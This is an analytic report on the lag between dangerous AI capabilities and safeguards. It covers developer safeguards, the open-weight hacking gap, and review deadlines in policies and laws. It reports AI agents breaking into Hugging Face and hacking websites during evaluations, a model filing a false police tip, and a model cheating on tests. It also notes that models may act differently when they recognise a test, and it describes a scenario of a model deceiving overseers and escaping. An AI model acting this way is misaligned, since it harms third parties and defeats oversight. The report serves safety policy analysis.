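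The safeguards took longer than 87 days to build. Researchers had published the classifier method in January 2025, after thousands of hours of attempts to break it. Before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the new classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of those researchers had joined an earlier bounty programme in 2024. If preparation began with that programme, it took at least 4.7 months, and possibly much longer.

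On launch day, Anthropic still did not know whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The model had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic added that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. A company that waits for a firm result will therefore tend to wait longer as its models get closer to being dangerous.

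The safeguards were also unfinished. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had limited the flow of data out of its systems to make model weights harder to steal, but called these limits "preliminary". Attackers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic had identified fixes for them. It aimed to strengthen its classifiers against new jailbreaks within days to weeks of discovery, so each new one brings another short lag even after the safeguard is officially in force.

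OpenAI took its first comparable step two months later, on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. The associated safeguards took effect at launch. On 27 June, *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology* (Werner, 2025) had reported that the company expected its models to approach its "High" threshold for biology.

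The 20 days between the warning and the launch are an even poorer measure of engineering time than Anthropic's 87, because OpenAI's June statement already set out a plan for safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It also notes that an agent that can browse may find an answer online, so a high score does not show that the model could have worked it out. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, so it could launch its safeguards before settling whether the model met the threshold.

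### Safeguards against hacking

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025, OpenAI judged the coding model to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". OpenAI also placed the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February 2026, announced the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

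The 78 days from forecast to classification equal 0.3 doublings at AISI's November estimate of an eight-month doubling time, or 0.5 at its February estimate of 4.7 months. If GPT-5.3-Codex did cross the threshold, OpenAI's public warning came at most about half a doubling before it did. That would have been enough time to switch on a nearly ready safeguard, but very little time to build one from scratch.

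OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as a request to steal passwords. Automated monitors also look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Falling back on an existing model is probably much quicker than building a system that can separate legitimate from malicious hacking requests in detail, but users the monitors miss still get the stronger model. OpenAI later extended this approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards at the High level for hacking.

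Anthropic limited the risk from Mythos Preview mainly by restricting who could use it. Early signs of strong general abilities during training worried the company, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a small group of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

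General release had to wait for better safeguards. By 13 June, Anthropic had released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a small number of trusted partners. At most 109 days therefore passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the general release of a comparable model with safeguards, or about 0.8 doublings at AISI's February estimate.

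The public did not have access to the model for most of those 109 days, but Anthropic's staff were using it after a single day's review. Anthropic describes problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems in its own safety processes that it found only after it had started using the model.

Mythos Preview also kept changing. Only the newer version, which AISI tested after the 7 April release, could complete Cooling Tower, so the release date is the wrong starting date for that ability. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

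### Noticing harmful conduct

Some lags begin with something a model has done rather than something a test suggests it could do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an independent investigation of the break-in in August. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by 25 September that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety, after a series of such incidents. On 30 September, METR's president discussed the break-in before a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The changes to training therefore came at most about two to three months after the break-in.

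The events at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face also prompted Anthropic to carry out a large retrospective review of its own records. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, describes an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not noticed until the review. Without the break-in, the detection lag would probably have been longer, but nobody can say by how much.

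In another case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The delay probably had more to do with how closely the company monitored its models than with the difficulty of measuring advanced abilities, since submitting an online form takes very little skill.

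METR examined that monitoring in October as part of its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

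This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it cannot establish how good the methods are. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In March, METR had already noted minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment missed, and warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

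If those doubts are right, the two-month delay over the police tip is not a typical detection lag, because Anthropic eventually detected that incident. More serious or better hidden conduct could go unnoticed for longer.

### The observed lags compared

The table starts each lag at the earliest date the documents support and uses researchers' closest available estimate of the doubling time for that period. The two rows on biological weapons use METR's seven-month estimate for software because there is no estimate for biology.

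| Case | First seen or suspected | Response or safeguards in force | Lag in months | Doubling time used (months) | Lag in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 2.9 | 7 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, High in biology | By 27 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | At least 0.7 | 7 | At least 0.1 |
| OpenAI, High in hacking | 19 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 2.6 | 8 | 0.3 |
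| Mythos Preview, restricted release | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Comparable model with safeguards, general release | 24 February 2026 | By 13 June 2026 | Up to 3.6 | 4.7 | Up to 0.8 |
| Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research | Possibly by 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 (METR's review only) | At least 3.7 | 4.2 | At least 0.9 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Slower training reported by 25 September 2026 | Up to 2.8 | 4.7 | Up to 0.6 |
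| False police tip | July 2026 | Detected and reported about two months later | About 2 | 4.7 | About 0.4 |

The last column depends heavily on which trend estimate was available. With AISI's later estimate of a 4.2-month doubling time for software, the ASL-3 lag was 0.7 doublings instead of 0.4.

The first three lags all end on the day a company launched a new model, and two of them also begin on a launch day. So they reflect the companies' release schedules at least as much as how fast their engineers worked. The safeguards may have been ready weeks before launch, or the company may have held the model back until they were. Public documents rarely show which happened, and only an internal record of when the safeguards first passed their tests could settle the question.

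Starting dates are even less reliable. Anthropic saw signs of Mythos Preview's abilities during training, before its internal release on 24 February, a date the public learned only in April. In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it did not plan to release. According to the commentary on that report, the model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Measuring lags from public release will miss abilities that first appear in internal models like this one.

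Preparing safeguards in advance shortens the recorded lag and brings protection sooner, but it also makes the record a poor guide to how long a new safeguard takes. Once OpenAI had safeguards for biology, it could apply them to later models at launch, so the additional lag was close to zero. Anthropic was ready in 2.9 months, but a company with no classifier, trained testers or agreed threshold for the danger it faces should not expect to match that. Counting from the end of 2024, Anthropic's ASL-3 preparations took at least 0.7 doublings using the doubling time estimated at the time, or 1.1 using the later estimate.

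None of the cases covers the total lag, L. In the three cases where a company classified a model as a precaution, no test had firmly shown that the model was over the threshold, so the evaluation-to-mitigation lag has no definite start. The delay in the police case concerns conduct, not a capability. Adding the longest figures would not give a realistic total, because they come from different risks and some overlap.

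The selection of cases is also favourable. Every safeguard in the table comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the companies wrote most of the documents themselves. Developers that publish detailed reports are probably better prepared than those that do not, and a company that missed a dangerous capability cannot report it. The table therefore cannot show the industry's typical or worst-case lag.

This case gives a rough minimum for planning. Even a company that had prepared, and that could restrict access while it worked, took up to 3.6 months to go from first using a model with dangerous hacking abilities internally to releasing a comparable one widely with safeguards. To cover that lag, the danger level would have to be 1.7 times the trigger if capabilities double every 4.7 months, and 2.3 times if they double every three months. These ratios don't allow for measurement error or for the time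 before the first internal use.

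## How long before a capability spreads beyond its developer

A developer's safeguards protect the public only while nobody can get the same capability without them. That ends, at the latest, when another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can then remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. For hacking, most recent estimates are that this happens four to seven months after the first comparable closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). By those estimates, everyone who runs vulnerable software has at most that long to secure it, and attackers might jailbreak or steal the closed model sooner.

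### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with older closed models. The first test had 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

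The second test used longer simulated attacks, including The Last Ones, with ten runs per model and 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives this test less weight because it has few such simulations and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

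The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that the July result was no basis for predicting whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. A joint test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggested that they had not yet done so. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

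Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up after that jump. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models perform about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held", though the capability now available to everyone is much greater than it was in July.

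### Why the estimates differ

Lyptus Research found that open-weight models trail closed models in hacking by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is the same, so open-weight models are one doubling behind. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, using a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI.

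Estimates of the gap are mostly shorter for general ability than for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or eight points on its general index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Its hacking ability was similar to that of a model released four months earlier, while its overall ability was similar to that of a model released six months earlier. Whether hacking spreads faster than other skills therefore depends on the test.

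| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several, January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated attacks | About 5 |
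| Lyptus, 2026 | Open-weight models | Hacking time horizon | 5.7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | Overall ability | 4 |

Some tests make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The most likely explanation is that public questions, or close copies of them, end up in training data. Models can also get correct answers by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, although it succeeded at multistage attacks in separate tests.

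Other features of the tests make the gap look wider than it is. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker would. These models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. However, extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the steps where it stalls.

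All these estimates also measure past delays, by giving the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched. Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model that was 3.4 months older. The best closed model when GLM-5.2 matched it already scored 60. If the best closed model has just improved by a large amount, open-weight models could take longer to catch up than they did last time.

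At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a gap of four to seven months is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings, so the best closed models lead the newest open-weight models by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. If closed models start doubling every three months and open-weight developers stay the same number of doublings behind, the gap shrinks to 2.6 to 4.5 months. It may not shrink if the speedup comes from AI research assistants that only the closed developers have, because open-weight models would then fall further behind.

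### The case for using the gap as a buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

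She argues that training the best model gets steadily more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. A capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid, and more people can reach that level every year. Controls on misuse would have to become increasingly invasive even as they became less effective.

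The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no ingredient that stays as scarce.

Toner supports limited delay, including the current practice of keeping the best models private for a while, but objects to making permanent denial of access the goal. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adaptation to complement controls on the models themselves. Toner's examples of adaptation include training critical infrastructure operators, building the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and planning for recovery from a major attack. She describes them as illustrations,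 not expert recommendations.

She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the capability sooner. Forecasting takes fewer resources and works like a lower trigger, because defenders can begin before any model has the capability. But organisations with many other problems may ignore a warning about something no model can yet do.

### Fixing software before the deadline

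Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview tested this idea in practice. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to the paper, this head start ended with GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own. Z.ai released that model less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

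Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Epoch's hacking index suggests a somewhat longer head start for closed models. If Lee and Barry's lag of six to seven months is measured back from August, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the time to fix security bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that it fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

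A fix protects people only once they install it, though. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, in case some users are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Several months is most of the window, and a browser is among the easiest software to update. A hospital or a water company that has to test each update, or shut down equipment to install it, probably needs longer.

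Published fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed it 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

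Those attacks were harder than the price suggests. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the team had spent about the same amount. But stronger models have succeeded even without seeing the source code. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code is not public.

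Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one update could wait almost seven days for the next, which leaves an attacker with GLM-5.3 at least five days to use it. Defenders therefore have months to find and repair old flaws before open-weight models can find them, and after that only days to get each new fix to users.

The first of these jobs was not finished when the window closed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026, widely called "Black October", that strained emergency response teams. Lambert thinks the strain looks like "the system working", as more people join in repairing the internet, but he expects it to take a long time for the number of newly found flaws to level off. The wave does not show that attackers were using open-weight models, since defenders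 also use AI to find and report flaws.

### Biology takes longer

Nobody has published a comparable figure for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its hacking result to other capabilities. If the gap is similar, several of the main defences would take longer than that to put in place.

One defence is to have companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for rules on such screening, and the requirement for federally funded buyers was due to start in April 2025. That 18-month wait is almost twice the ten-month gap at the top of the range AISI measured for 2025. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine took nearly 11 months, slightly longer than that gap. The goal of producing a vaccine in 100 days would fit within even a four-month gap, if developers can meet it.

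The buffer for biology may also have begun by early 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner interpreted the statement that way. If open-weight models trail the leading models by no more than ten months in biology, the buffer ran out by the end of that year. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, though refusals matter less once people can remove them.

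### When the window closes early

Theft can eliminate the window, and a theft kept secret will not show up in comparisons of published models. The open-weight gap is therefore a poor guide to when a hostile government will get a capability, though a better one to when ordinary criminals will.

A rival can also distil a closed model by training its own model on the closed one's answers. The rival needs only access, so it can start when the closed model goes on sale. Distillation may copy some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if closed models refuse to write exploits and so leave few examples to copy. In that case, their safeguards also slow the spread of hacking skills.

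Open-weight developers can delay the spread of a capability themselves. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so either Moonshot removed little data or the model's general ability made up for much of the loss.

Keeping a capability closed also hinders defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because US models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were telling organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) thinks the agencies had concluded that these capabilities could no longer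 be restricted to people with good intentions.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, to prevent enormous damage, especially if several new threats arrive at once. New techniques could also suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Even so, she thinks using the available time will achieve more than trying to deny access indefinitely.

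To adapt, people must also survive the first failures well enough to learn from them. That is realistic for most cyberattacks, but much less so for an engineered pandemic that spreads before a vaccine exists. Toner excludes AI systems that escape human control from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Such a system could do harm before its release, so the months before an open-weight equivalent appears would offer no protection against it.

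## Review cycles in company policies and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules on when they test their models and what they do with the results. The European Union and several American states have added deadlines. The time limits range from 24 hours to a year, but none sets a fixed number of days for a company to have a working safeguard in place after a test finds a dangerous capability. Most are for paperwork, and most start when a company releases a model, when it discovers an incident or on a set calendar date.

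### What makes a company test again

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in a report can therefore be almost seven months old by the time the next one comes out. A capability that doubles every 4.7 months would grow about 2.8-fold in that time.

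Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. For a model that only its staff use, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no deadline for this determination, and the 30-day rule does not cover chemical and biological weapons.

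The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Two people can decide quickly, which helps when capabilities double every few months, but the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

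OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to test every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. It also requires tests when a change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, could make an earlier assessment obsolete. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the company needs slower research, such as laboratory studies, to find out. Senior management makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

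OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. Under the framework, the company decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European code of practice.

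The exemption for unchanged capabilities is risky because people can find better ways to use a model without changing its weights, as researchers did with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, so it would have to repeat the elicitation to know that the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on early-warning tests. When a model reaches an alert level, the company writes a response plan for internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review. It also reviews a written safety argument before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large-scale internal uses. The company promises to test regularly but does not say how often.

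### Safeguards before release

OpenAI's framework has no deadline for safeguards because the company may not release a model at its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Slow work on safeguards therefore delays the release rather than exposing the public to that risk. A deadline could be worse, since a company with 90 days to add a safeguard might release the model without it on the first day. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has.

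This condition does much less for models already in use. OpenAI promises to check any evidence that its safeguards are failing and to review the safeguards, but it sets no time limit. The rules for use inside the company depend on the risk. A model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. A model at the High level for biology needs safeguards against misuse only before external release, although controls against theft apply earlier.

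Models at OpenAI's higher, Critical level need safeguards during development, and the company promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

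OpenAI has since proposed moving the requirement earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would cover the period before internal use, but OpenAI was still working on a framework for it.

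One of OpenAI's thresholds has a delay in its definition. A model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace "sustainably for several months". Three months at that pace would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If time horizons doubled every seven months at the 2024 pace, they would grow 4.4-fold in those three months, before OpenAI could confirm that the model had met this test. The framework also has an earlier test, whether an AI agent outperforms human research scientists, but gives no number for it.

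In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk if required safeguards were not ready, but did not define "promptly". The current policy lists future safeguards in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for the coming months and years. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

### The older rules based on computing power

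The first company policies tied testing to growth in effective compute, so tests came more often when progress sped up. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a full round of tests after every fourfold rise, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for tests after every twofold rise. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress.

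An example in Anthropic's current policy shows how a rule that requires a test after each fourfold rise in effective compute adjusts to faster progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months. If progress then doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the next test is due after 3.8 months, while a fixed six-month interval would not change.

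But effective compute is a poor measure of danger. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting that advances in reasoning could give models new capabilities with less training than before, so a model might become much more capable long before its effective compute rose fourfold.

Anthropic kept the fourfold compute rule when it revised its policy in October 2024, but extended the three-month testing interval to six months. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and Anthropic (2026) attributes better elicitation to the extra time. The company had also found that the three-month schedule forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The current policy has no compute rule, and the regular schedule now applies to the Risk Reports.

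That is a good reason not to run every thorough test four times a year, but a company could run quick automated tests every month and slower studies every six months. OpenAI's framework already combines automated tests with periodic "deep dives". If capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold between tests six months apart, compared with 1.6-fold between tests three months apart.

The 2024 revision also dropped a buffer meant to keep models a sixfold increase in effective compute below a dangerous threshold. Because tests were due after each fourfold increase, a model with exactly that buffer at one test would still have been a factor of 1.5 below the threshold when the next was due. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and concluded that it could not use its methods to predict the right buffer size with confidence.

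### Deadlines in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training compute reaches 10^25 operations, or when they know that it will. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to assess a model's risks before it goes on the market, update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exemptions, and review their safety frameworks every year. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

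California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

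New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

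The table shows how much capability could grow during each interval if it doubled every 4.7 months.

| Interval | What is due | What starts the interval | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident report, New York | Learning of an incident | 1.0 |
| 2 weeks | Notice to the European Commission | Training compute | 1.1 |
| 15 days | Incident report, California | Discovery of an incident | 1.1 |
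| 30 days | Analysis of an internal model, Anthropic | The company's own finding of greater risk | 1.2 |
| 3 months | Summary of risks from internal use, California | Calendar | 1.6 |
| 6 months | Risk Report, Anthropic (longest gap) | Previous report | 2.4 |
| 6 months | Decision on updating a model's safety report, OpenAI | Calendar | 2.4 |
| 12 months | Independent audit, Illinois | Calendar | 5.9 |
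| 12 months | Review of the safety framework, OpenAI | Calendar | 5.9 |

If the doubling time fell to three months, capabilities would grow 4-fold in six months and 16-fold in a year. Within the deadlines of 30 days or less, they would still grow less than 1.3-fold.

### Why the starting point matters

The shortest deadlines mostly start with an incident, so they do little to limit capability growth before the first harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries after the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, as well as some deception by a model outside a test. A high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is neither, so a model could cross the danger level without triggering the 15-day deadline.

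Incident reporting deadlines also do not include the time it takes to notice an incident. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a law had required a report within 15 days of discovery, most of that delay could have passed before the 15 days began. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours would have saved 12 days.

Rules that take effect when a model is released protect customers but don't cover the company's own earlier use of it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's unreleased model speeds up AI research about tenfold. Tests show that the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and hack its way out of the company's systems. The company uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will build something similar. Some employees are worried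 but don't know whom in government to contact.

California's three-month summaries address part of this problem by covering internal use. The EU's position is less clear. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the law does not cover the companies' testing because of a research exemption.

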